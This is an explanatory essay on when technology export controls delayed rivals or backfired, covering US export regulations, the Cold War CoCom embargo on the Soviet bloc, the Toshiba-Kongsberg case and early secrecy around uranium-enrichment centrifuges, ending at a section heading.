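# When controls on the spread of technology delayed rivals and when they backfired

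## What technology controls do and how their effects are measured

An export control is a legal rule that bans sending a product, software or know-how abroad or to foreign nationals, or requires a licence to do so. Governments use export controls to keep a technology from a particular country or organisation, called the target, most often because the technology has military uses. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the bans. The United States adopted its first comprehensive peacetime system in 1949. The same year, it and its European allies set up CoCom, the committee that coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional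 Research Service guide for Congress, traces the American system from 1949 to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President lasting authority over exports of dual-use goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. According to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, the US government increasingly uses these controls, for example to keep advanced chips from China's military.

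### The legal tools

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces them. The regulations centre on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories. Each entry describes an item and gives the reason for controlling it. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the use, so listing an item does not ban its export. The same machine may go to Canada without a licence but need one for China.

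An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau, which can refer the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to interagency committees and can reach the President. Officials may approve a sale on conditions, such as limits on where the buyer may use the item. The strictness of a control therefore depends as much on the licensing officers as on the list. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that officials had historically approved most licences for listed chip technology bound for China.

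While the control list applies to every buyer in a country, the Entity List applies to named foreign companies, institutes and individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997. The Bureau's rules let officials list anyone they reasonably believe is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry sets out which goods need a licence. For several of the Chinese technology firms that Khan examined, the requirement covered everything under the Bureau's jurisdiction, with a presumption that officials would refuse applications.

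A listed company can own companies that are not on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tried to close that gap by applying the same restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027.

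Know-how can leave a country without any shipment. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. The New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, gives an example in its staff guidance, *Deemed Export*: passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as sending it to China. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. The Bureau reviewed more than 1,100 applications for deemed exports in 2019, and about 44 percent concerned Chinese nationals. In a 2023 essay on the continuity of US policy, the historians Krige and Daniels date the first attempts to control such knowledge to the 1940s. Officials made these attempts because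 much of a complex manufacturing process depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

American rules also cover some goods made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, one test is whether controlled American parts exceed a set share of a foreign product's value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for the most heavily restricted ones, while for some sensitive items any controlled American content is enough. For example, if a hypothetical German machine worth $1 million contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, its maker can ship it to most countries without asking the US government, but a sale to a country with the 10 percent threshold falls under American rules. The test had a large gap when Khan wrote, because American design work did not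 count once it had gone into a physical chip. A processor that the US firm AMD designed at home and had made in Taiwan could therefore fall outside the rules under this test.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign item can fall under US jurisdiction because of how it was made, even if it contains nothing American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* cover an item if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Because chip factories around the world use American equipment, the rule gives the US government some control over chips that American firms neither designed nor built.

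Arms come under a separate and stricter regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), a company must register with the department before it can apply for a licence, and it needs approval to export weapons, services such as training, and technical data. Licences are required based on the article, regardless of the buyer, and few countries are exempt. ITAR also has no 25 percent allowance, so a foreign product with a single American munitions component needs State Department approval even when one NATO member sells it to another. The controls on a technology therefore depend heavily on which department's list it is on. Encryption software and commercial satellites have both been on the State Department's list at times.

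Exporting states also coordinate their controls, because a target can often buy elsewhere what one government withholds. The 48 states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common conditions for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology to countries without nuclear weapons. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in the 1990s, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, but they cannot block one another's sales as CoCom's members could.

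### Five outcomes, often at the same time

The simplest effect of a control is denial, meaning the target does not get the item. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, is a nearly pure case. The Bureau put it on the Entity List in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron, just as Jinhua was starting up machines in a new $6 billion plant. According to Khan, staff of the equipment supplier Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, engineers from other American suppliers and the Dutch firm ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

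Denial of an item seldom lasts forever, so delay matters more in most cases. Delay is how much later the target got a capability than it would have without the control. Leakage occurs when the target gets the controlled item anyway, through smuggling, theft, resale, renting or a gap in the law. Substitution occurs when the target replaces the item with one it makes at home or buys from another supplier. American law has taken account of substitution since 1969, when Congress directed officials to consider whether foreigners could supply a comparable good. Under the current regulation, "foreign availability" exists when a non-US source in fact offers an item of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

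A control backfires when it leaves the country that imposed it worse off than no control would have, usually by creating rivals or weakening that country's own industry. Substitution alone does not count as backfire, because the controlling country may still be better off if the target's domestic version is more expensive and worse.

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei experienced most of these effects at once. It was denied some American technology after the Bureau put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Several American chip firms stopped supplying it, and Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, stopped sending updates. China's top chip-design software firm admitted that it could not replace what was lost. But Huawei had spent the previous year stockpiling American components, and there was leakage through a legal gap, as other chip firms kept selling to it lawfully from factories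 outside the United States. There was also substitution, as Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon already designed about a fifth of the chips Huawei needed, and Huawei's phones came to contain fewer American parts.

In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei, but not every supplier stopped selling. Of the three companies in the world that could make the hard disk drives Huawei wanted, two stopped. The third, Seagate, became Huawei's only source and supplied about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion, in a little over a year. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) announced what was then the largest standalone administrative penalty in the agency's history for these sales.

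### Why success is hard to see

Judging whether a control delayed anyone requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, an investment newsletter article, Klement (2026) draws on a European Commission study by Bonnet and colleagues to report that US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent after the recent bans, while China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. He concludes that the bans failed to slow China's rise as a supplier. These figures don't support that conclusion, because without the bans China's share might have risen by 10 percent or by 40. A share of all chips is also a poor measure of restrictions that, as Klement acknowledges, mainly targeted the most advanced ones. Defenders of controls also skip this comparison. Fergusson and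 colleagues attribute the Soviet collapse partly to the success of Cold War export controls, but only in passing and with no estimate of how the Soviet Union would have fared without them.

To estimate how quickly a target would have progressed without a control, researchers look at its earlier plans, its progress in related technologies that weren't restricted, or the progress of similar countries that could buy the technology freely. These estimates are rough, and an error of a year or two is often as large as the delay being measured.

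The way governments choose their targets also makes controls look less effective. They restrict countries that badly want a technology and have the money and engineers to pursue it, and these countries are the most likely to succeed despite a control. This selection also makes it harder to tell whether a control backfired, because a country that invests heavily in a domestic industry afterward may be reacting to the control or carrying out a plan that prompted it. Khan describes the tightening of American chip controls as partly a response to Beijing's existing drive for a domestic semiconductor industry under its "Made in China 2025" programme, so at least some of the Chinese effort came before the restrictions that critics blame for it.

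Smuggling prosecutions and rivals' unexpected new products make the news, but orders that buyers never placed go unrecorded. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service guide reports, the Bureau reviewed 32,993 licence applications for tangible goods, approved about 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and refused just over 1 percent. The guide suggests that refusals are rare partly because exporters know which buyers and uses the Bureau will turn down and do not apply, so the refusal rate may understate how much trade the controls stop.

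The bias also runs the other way, because undetected smuggling leaves no public trace either. Targets have their own reasons for silence. Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argues that American pressure has made China's technology industry more secretive and its real level harder for outsiders to judge (虎嗅网, *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？*, 2026, a Chinese translation of his analysis). If he is right, controls can make their own effects harder to measure. Official data have also been thin. The Bureau did not have to give Congress yearly reports on licence applications involving listed entities and on its checks of end users until a new law required them in August 2025 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

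Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a stake in what it shows. Companies lose sales because of controls, so they have reason to play up the costs and how easily rivals will replace them. EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, a brief report of a November 2026 television interview, relays the view of Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back the country's own industry. Agencies want to show that their work matters. The Bureau's announcement presented the Seagate penalty as an enforcement success, which it was, but the same case documents 7.4 million drives that reached Huawei.

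Officials and companies can honestly draw opposite conclusions from a product's superiority, and a 1969 House hearing recorded such a dispute. If an American product was distinctly better than its foreign competitors, officials could call the difference significant and refuse the sale. The companies replied that this difference was what won them the business, and that they would have lost the market for good by the time others closed the gap.

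### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, a target would obtain a technology in 2030 if there were no control. A control with no leakage would delay this until 2034, when the target's own engineers would develop the technology unaided. But some of the controlled goods leak, and the target obtains the technology in 2032.

The delay is 2032 minus 2030, or two years. Without leakage, it would have been four. A newspaper in 2032 might correctly report that the target "got it anyway", but the control would still have delayed it by two years. The value of that delay depends on what the controlling country did with the time. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants Washington to pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in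 innovation at home.

Of the three dates, only 2032 can be observed. The no-control date of 2030 is an estimate. If the target would have needed until 2032 even without the control, the control achieved nothing. If it would have succeeded in 2028, the control delayed it by four years. The observed facts would be the same in each case, so a confident verdict on the control depends mostly on a guess about the no-control date.

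Now suppose the target begins to export its own version in 2036. This does not undo the delay, but measuring the control's effect on exports requires a second counterfactual: when the target would have started exporting if it had been free to buy the technology. If it had always planned an export industry and would have had one by 2034, the control also delayed its exports by two years. But it might have kept buying from abroad, with little reason to pay for its own factories, and not exported until 2045. In that case the control delayed its possession of the technology by two years but brought its exports forward by nine. The controlling country's firms lose customers, and third countries can buy from a seller who ignores the control, which weakens future controls. A control can therefore both delay a rival and backfire, and a study that stops in 2033 would miss the effect on exports.

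### Four questions for every case

Asking the same four questions about each control makes it possible to compare controls on technologies as different as centrifuges and software, and to look for the features that were associated with delay, leakage or backfire.

Judging a control requires knowing what the government controlled and why. Controls on machines, designs and people's skills can have different results, and a control meant to gain five years should not count as a failure for not lasting fifty. Governments often have mixed motives. In a 1984 memo quoted by Krige and Daniels, someone at the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" and suspected that controls imposed in the name of security were protecting the commercial lead of American firms. If that was part of the aim, lost sales by allies were a success to some officials and a cost to others.

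Measuring a control's effect requires establishing when the target obtained a first sample, when it had a working capability, and when it could produce in quantity. A country may buy, steal or copy one machine years before it can make a thousand. How long it takes to get from one to the other depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand, improve and mass-produce what it obtains.

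A control's effects include losses to the country that imposed it. Lost sales are the easiest to count. It is harder to estimate the money that firms would have put back into research, and harder still to measure the loss of allies' goodwill. Krige and Daniels argue that asking only whether controls work leaves out much of their effect on politics at home and abroad.

Factors other than a control can affect when a target acquires a technology. A target may be late because it is poor, badly managed or short of trained people, and the control then gets credit for a delay that would have happened anyway. It may be early because it started long before the control, or because a foreign supplier not bound by the control was willing to sell.

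## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

CoCom lasted 45 years, and scholars still disagree about what it achieved. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that it worked despite its faults. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), are more doubtful and draw three lessons from its history. First, the list of controlled goods grows over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect. Second, the embargo did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Third, it caused conflict between the United States and its allies, even though a common enemy and little trade with the Soviet bloc made cooperation unusually easy.

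### An informal committee in Paris

CoCom's members ran it as a gentlemen's agreement, without a treaty, because some European governments did not want to discriminate openly against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly and privately in Paris, and agreed on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Each government enforced them under its own law. A related body, ChinCom, ran a stricter embargo on China that began in response to China's part in the Korean War.

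The committee lacked adequate staff, space and equipment, a problem senior officials discussed when they met in 1983, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study by an expert panel. Enforcement was also uneven. Galeev and Sastry note that of the seventeen eventual members, only the United States controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

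A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the members had settled on a narrow list. When relations between the blocs eased in the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve missile guidance. As American requests multiplied, other members made more of their own and sometimes ignored CoCom altogether.

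### Why the lists grew

American officials said they wanted a short list, but it was hard to limit because a factory that can make good civilian computers can also make military ones. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States should worry less about finished products than about the know-how to design and manufacture them. What happened to Soviet copies of Western chips supports this argument. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so the change widened the controls. The Pentagon drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering about fifteen broad fields. Bucy's group also favoured controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that these computers would raise the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

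Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed restrictions for foreign policy reasons, and Presidents Carter and Reagan invoked it over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Other CoCom governments had agreed to withhold military technology but not to use export controls as punishment. American companies also disliked these restrictions because they could not predict from year to year which contracts they would be able to honour.

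Domestic politics also favored tighter controls. Soviet units drove into Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had classed as harmless. Members of Congress who distrusted détente seized on this, and licensing officials learned that refusing a license was safer than approving one. After the invasion, the United States pressed its allies to restrict personal computers. In the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a 2025 podcast, Mastanduno explains the reasoning that a country unable to buy a supercomputer might get close to one by linking many small machines. The allies replied that anyone could buy those machines on a street corner.

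### Spies, diverted goods and the Farewell papers

In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. By the mid-1980s it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, according to the US Department of Defense's unclassified white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Much of the white paper's information came from the Farewell papers, internal Soviet documents that a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave to the West in 1981. They record Soviet arms ministries' requests for particular Western documents and machines, which collectors met those requests, and how much the ministries thought they had saved.

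Between 1976 and 1980 collectors fully met more than 3,500 of these requests. A separate programme bought production equipment in bulk, often illegally and through middlemen. Over about a decade it brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. Some Western companies took part knowingly. Lind and Mastanduno report that firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant.

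The best-known leakage figure came from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. The figure does not measure how well CoCom worked, because it is a share of what the Soviets obtained and leaves out what they failed to obtain. It also counts open collection along with covert operations, and spies took classified plans that no exporter would have applied to sell. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) concluded that espionage was the most valuable Soviet channel and that export controls do not stop it. Its example was radar that lets a fighter detect and attack aircraft flying below it. The Soviets estimated that American documents on the F-18 fighter had saved them some five years in developing their own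 version of the radar, and perfect enforcement of the CoCom lists would not have kept those documents from them. Heavy use of spies may even be a sign that the legal route was often closed.

In the early 1980s Soviet ministries issued more than 3,500 requests a year for Western technology, and collectors satisfied about a third of them, wholly or partly. The US Department of Defense took the unmet requests as a strong sign that Western industrial security, counterintelligence and export controls had an effect. That seems right, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of export controls from that of the other defences, and the ministries kept unmet requests open so that collectors could try again.

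About 70 percent of what the Soviets acquired was subject to national security controls, and the National Academies panel found roughly the same share before 1980 as after, when Western controls were stricter. The stricter rules could have stopped more goods without lowering this share, because a longer control list makes more of any given set of acquisitions count as controlled. The panel also warned that the Soviet officials who wrote the Farewell papers had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors. The Pentagon published the white paper while it was arguing for tighter controls.

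### Why a lead is not a delay

Most estimates of CoCom's effect measure how many years Soviet technology trailed Western technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. In 1981 Philip Hanson, whose *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations* is the standard study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped delay Soviet progress. In 1985 the US Department of Defense calculated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years, and attributed this largely to equipment obtained through diverted trade.

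Mountain's figure of two to five years is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 10 to 12, since they describe almost the same moment. They may differ partly because electronics is a wider field than microelectronics, but the size of a lead also depends heavily on how it is defined. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which equivalent civilian products first reached customers. By that measure, the Soviets were four to six years behind in microprocessors, three to five in memory chips and more than ten in fast magnetic storage. Counting the quantity and quality of production would have added several years. The CIA also expected the American lead to grow, in the same year that the Pentagon reported a sharp fall.

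The National Academies panel estimated that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. But in many categories, Soviet weapons already in service were as modern as the West's.

Even an exact figure for the Western lead would not show how much the embargo delayed the Soviets, because that depends on what they would have done without it. If American firms bring out a chip two years earlier than expected and the Soviets copy it on the date they had always planned, the lead grows by two years even though the Soviets have not been delayed. The CIA thought something like this was happening, with the Soviets making progress but the West and Japan advancing faster.

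The shrinking lead in the Pentagon's figures does not prove that the embargo failed, either. Without controls, the lead might have fallen from 11 years to two, in which case an embargo that held it at five would have preserved three years of it.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, come closer to a test by comparing periods of looser and tighter controls. Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, and the technology gap did not close in either period. If controls had been the main obstacle for the Soviets, they should have caught up somewhat in the 1970s. The comparison is rough, since détente loosened the embargo without ending it, and the Pentagon saw the lead in one field shrink from the mid-1970s on. Still, the comparison makes it hard to credit CoCom with most of the gap. Mastanduno thinks controls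 are worth having if the list stays short, but he expects them to contribute only modestly.

### The pipeline dispute and the Toshiba case

The embargo's clearest harm was to relations among the countries that ran it. In 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies as well as American ones. European firms then held contracts for a pipeline to carry Soviet gas. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and honor their contracts, and the sanctions had little effect on the Soviet Union.

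The largest scandal in CoCom's history came a few years later. In the early 1980s the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the Soviets with computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom's rules barred. Officials in both countries had let the exports through under false descriptions. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced than any the Soviets had made before, and so quiet that NATO had trouble tracking them.

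Toshiba had turned the Soviets down at first, but it changed its mind on learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. Those sales also broke the rules, though by much less. The French government defended them by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

It is hard to say how much the machines contributed to the quieting. The US Department of Defense had already listed acoustic analysers among the equipment that Soviet collectors had obtained for submarine quieting, so the Soviets were also working on the problem in other ways. A better propeller also removes only part of a submarine's noise. Still, this is the strongest case of CoCom leakage with a military result, because a few machines could make propellers for a whole fleet. The National Academies panel called such items "keystone equipment"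 and thought that losing a few units of most other products would seldom matter much.

Congress responded harshly in 1988, barring imports from the subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, and shutting the parent company out of federal contracts, both for three years. Galeev and Sastry overstate this when they write that the White House banned all imports of Toshiba products. They more convincingly trace the punishment partly to American worry about Japan as a commercial rival. Other diversions, including some that helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, drew no comparable punishment.

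Critics also say the strict American rules of these years drove machine-tool customers to foreign firms, but the evidence is thin. Lind and Mastanduno say in general terms that American companies lost profits and market share to European and Japanese ones when Washington controlled more goods and enforced the rules harder than its partners did. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a policy paper critical of the licensing system, argues that competitors used the system to portray American firms as unreliable suppliers, and that Japan's controls required a twentieth as many licences. These claims are about exporters in general. Showing harm to machine-tool makers would require their sales figures from before and after the rules changed, and the industry was already in trouble. Japanese producers had taken so much of the American market that Washington negotiated limits on their machine-tool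 exports in 1986, before the scandal broke. Little good data on the costs of the controls existed at the time, and the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) had to rely on specially commissioned studies to fill what it called an "information void".

### Copying and its limits

If so much equipment got through, the Soviet lag needs another explanation. Lind and Mastanduno, drawing on the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War*, attribute it to Soviet planners' decision to acquire Western chips and copy them. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a chip and equipped a plant to make it, Western firms had moved on, so the strategy guaranteed that the Soviets would stay behind.

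At the time, the US Department of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and its makers had kept the digits of the American part number. The Soviet Ryad mainframes followed IBM's designs. The department expected copying to get harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the processing steps, which are not visible in the finished chip.

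Spreading a technology through the economy was harder still. Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting production quotas, and installing a new process could mean missing that year's quota. Secrecy kept research institutes from learning what others had already done, and designers sometimes designed products that factories could not make. Hanson found that imports of chemical plants led to continued dependence on foreign suppliers. In one case Soviet managers made a British exporter rewrite the instruction "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

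The best evidence for this view is a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for which the Soviets bought everything they needed. In the 1970s a Japanese company sold them a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory suited to military systems, with extensive documentation. According to the CIA, the plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the same year that it handed over the plant.

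*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND study, found that the Soviets learned well from foreign technology in sectors where they were already skilled, above all the military ones, but badly in the lagging sectors, where they concentrated their imports. This weakens the claim that the embargo was unnecessary because the Soviets made poor use of foreign technology. A control can only delay a country that would have used the item, and the arms industry, which CoCom was meant to hold back, was the part of the Soviet economy best able to use it.

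### Did the embargo make absorption harder?

Another reading is that the embargo itself caused part of the Soviet trouble with absorbing technology. A machine bought lawfully usually comes with the maker's engineers, spare parts and training, while a smuggled one comes with much less. Levin and colleagues observe that the Soviets mostly obtained finished products, without the inputs and skills to run, maintain or improve them. They blame Soviet policy for this, but a country that must buy in secret has few other options. Galeev and Sastry add that the Soviet Union was largely cut off from foreign engineers and their tacit knowledge. The rare exceptions, such as the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, made possible some of its few breakthroughs in computing.

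The experience of American firms building factories abroad supports this reading. The National Academies panel noted that companies needed much time and care to duplicate a product in their own foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to every detail of the process. Soviet engineers were trying to do the same with samples and stolen documents. The CIA thought that whole plants or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan would let the Soviets narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. If so, withholding them had some value.

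The embargo made Western computers scarce, and Soviet archives show ministries, factories and intelligence departments competing for the same ones. A truck plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want one IBM machine. The Soviet system made the shortage worse by failing to decide who should get each computer.

Internal causes seem to have held the Soviets back more than the embargo did, because they also struggled in industries where they could buy openly. The chemical industry had Western plants and foreign instructors and still did not learn to manage without them, and the Yerevan plant had its documentation but could not get decent metal. The embargo probably caused the most delay in chipmaking, where much of the skill lies in adjusting a process that no blueprint fully describes, but nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many years it added.

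The weakness of Soviet industry also limited how far the embargo could backfire. Soviet-made computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, let alone in the West, so CoCom did not create a Soviet export rival. The business that American firms lost went to companies in allied countries.

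## Gas centrifuges for enriching uranium

Controls on uranium enrichment aim at one kind of plant, whereas CoCom tried to hold back a whole bloc by restricting a long list of products. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. Most nuclear power stations run on lightly enriched uranium and a uranium bomb needs highly enriched uranium, but the same type of plant can make both. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, therefore counts enrichment among the most sensitive nuclear technologies, alongside the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, the other route to a bomb.

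### A plant that is easy to hide

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves outward, much as a dairy separator separates milk from cream. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a chain called a cascade. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, tried centrifuges but gave up on them because they kept breaking down, and turned to gaseous diffusion, which was expensive but worked.

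Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the centrifuge later changed who could build a bomb. In a passage quoted in Milan's (2025) blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, he writes that the Oak Ridge diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

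Acton puts the cost much higher than Kemp does, at a few hundred million dollars or more, whether a country works alone or from stolen designs. Kemp's estimate is for a plant that makes one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year, while Acton's is for developing the technology and enriching on a meaningful scale. Acton's estimate is more relevant to a government that wants an arsenal, but many states could afford even that.

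Centrifuge plants are also hard to find because they are small and use little power. A 1961 Oak Ridge study, included in a collection of declassified American records (Burr 2015), rated the chances of locating a deliberately hidden plant as "very poor". Half a century later, Acton still thought that finding such plants was almost certainly the biggest technical challenge for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

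### Refusals and secrecy, 1954 to 1961

In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a company in West Germany, which the Western Allies still occupied. The State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allied authorities blocked it that November. The refusal delayed the purchase by a few years, until after the occupation had ended, but officials estimated that three laboratory machines would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb. In 1960 a senator asked whether Brazil was really unable to copy something it had bought. The classification director of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, said Brazil lacked the knowledge to do so.

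The most important knowledge came from the Soviet Union. After the war, captured scientists working in Soviet laboratories, among them the Austrian Gernot Zippe, developed a simpler centrifuge that ran reliably. The Soviets later released Zippe, and American intelligence learned about him. The AEC brought him to Washington in 1957 and hired him the next year to reproduce his work at the University of Virginia. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which draws on Kemp's historical research, a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, then learned to make all the components and ran a working cascade within 15 months.

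Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need, in a secret 1960 study and a 1964 revision. The analysts sorted countries by their industry and education and assumed that each would try to build a small, hidden plant.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial, such as Sweden or West Germany | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
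| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | About 8 years, with an advanced country's help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The 1964 figures amount to an official estimate that secrecy could delay an advanced country by three years and an intermediate one by two. Controls could deny the technology entirely to the least developed countries, provided that nobody else helped them. The 1964 study put Pakistan in this group.

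American secrecy achieved little if other countries published their work. The AEC thought that West Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world, and German scientists worked on it openly in universities and companies. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and the AEC's chairman, John McCone, set out to persuade the West German, Dutch and British governments to classify new work and control exports. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, foresaw that Germany's neighbours might suspect a secret weapons programme and that German companies might suspect Washington of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel.

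The Germans agreed, to the Americans' surprise, although their law did not let them classify work that the British or Dutch left open. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The result, like CoCom, was an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", but it covered a single technology, and each of the four governments had its own programme to protect.

The campaign for secrecy also drew attention to the technology. A trade journal reported the confidential talks in August 1960, and in October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make a bomb. Time's *Atoms at Retail* speculated that Mao, Castro and Nasser might soon have a bomb. Burr notes that the coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. The harm may have been small, since the Germans had been publishing for years and governments with nuclear scientists would probably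 have heard of the centrifuge already.

Nobody involved expected secrecy to last. McCone thought it could "hold the line" only for a while but was "worth trying". The British pointed out that published work might already be enough to build an inefficient plant that could still make bomb material. The leading Dutch scientist, Jacob Kistemaker, replied in effect that the unpublished know-how was the part worth keeping secret. An AEC task force backed the controls in about 1967 but would not rule out that a country could make significant progress using only open sources.

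The controls had no effect on China, the country that American officials feared most. In 1959 the AEC's classification director named China as a reason to keep centrifuges off the open market, assuming that it would not have gaseous diffusion for many years. But China had already begun to build a diffusion plant, which it finished in 1963.

### From secrecy to lists of parts

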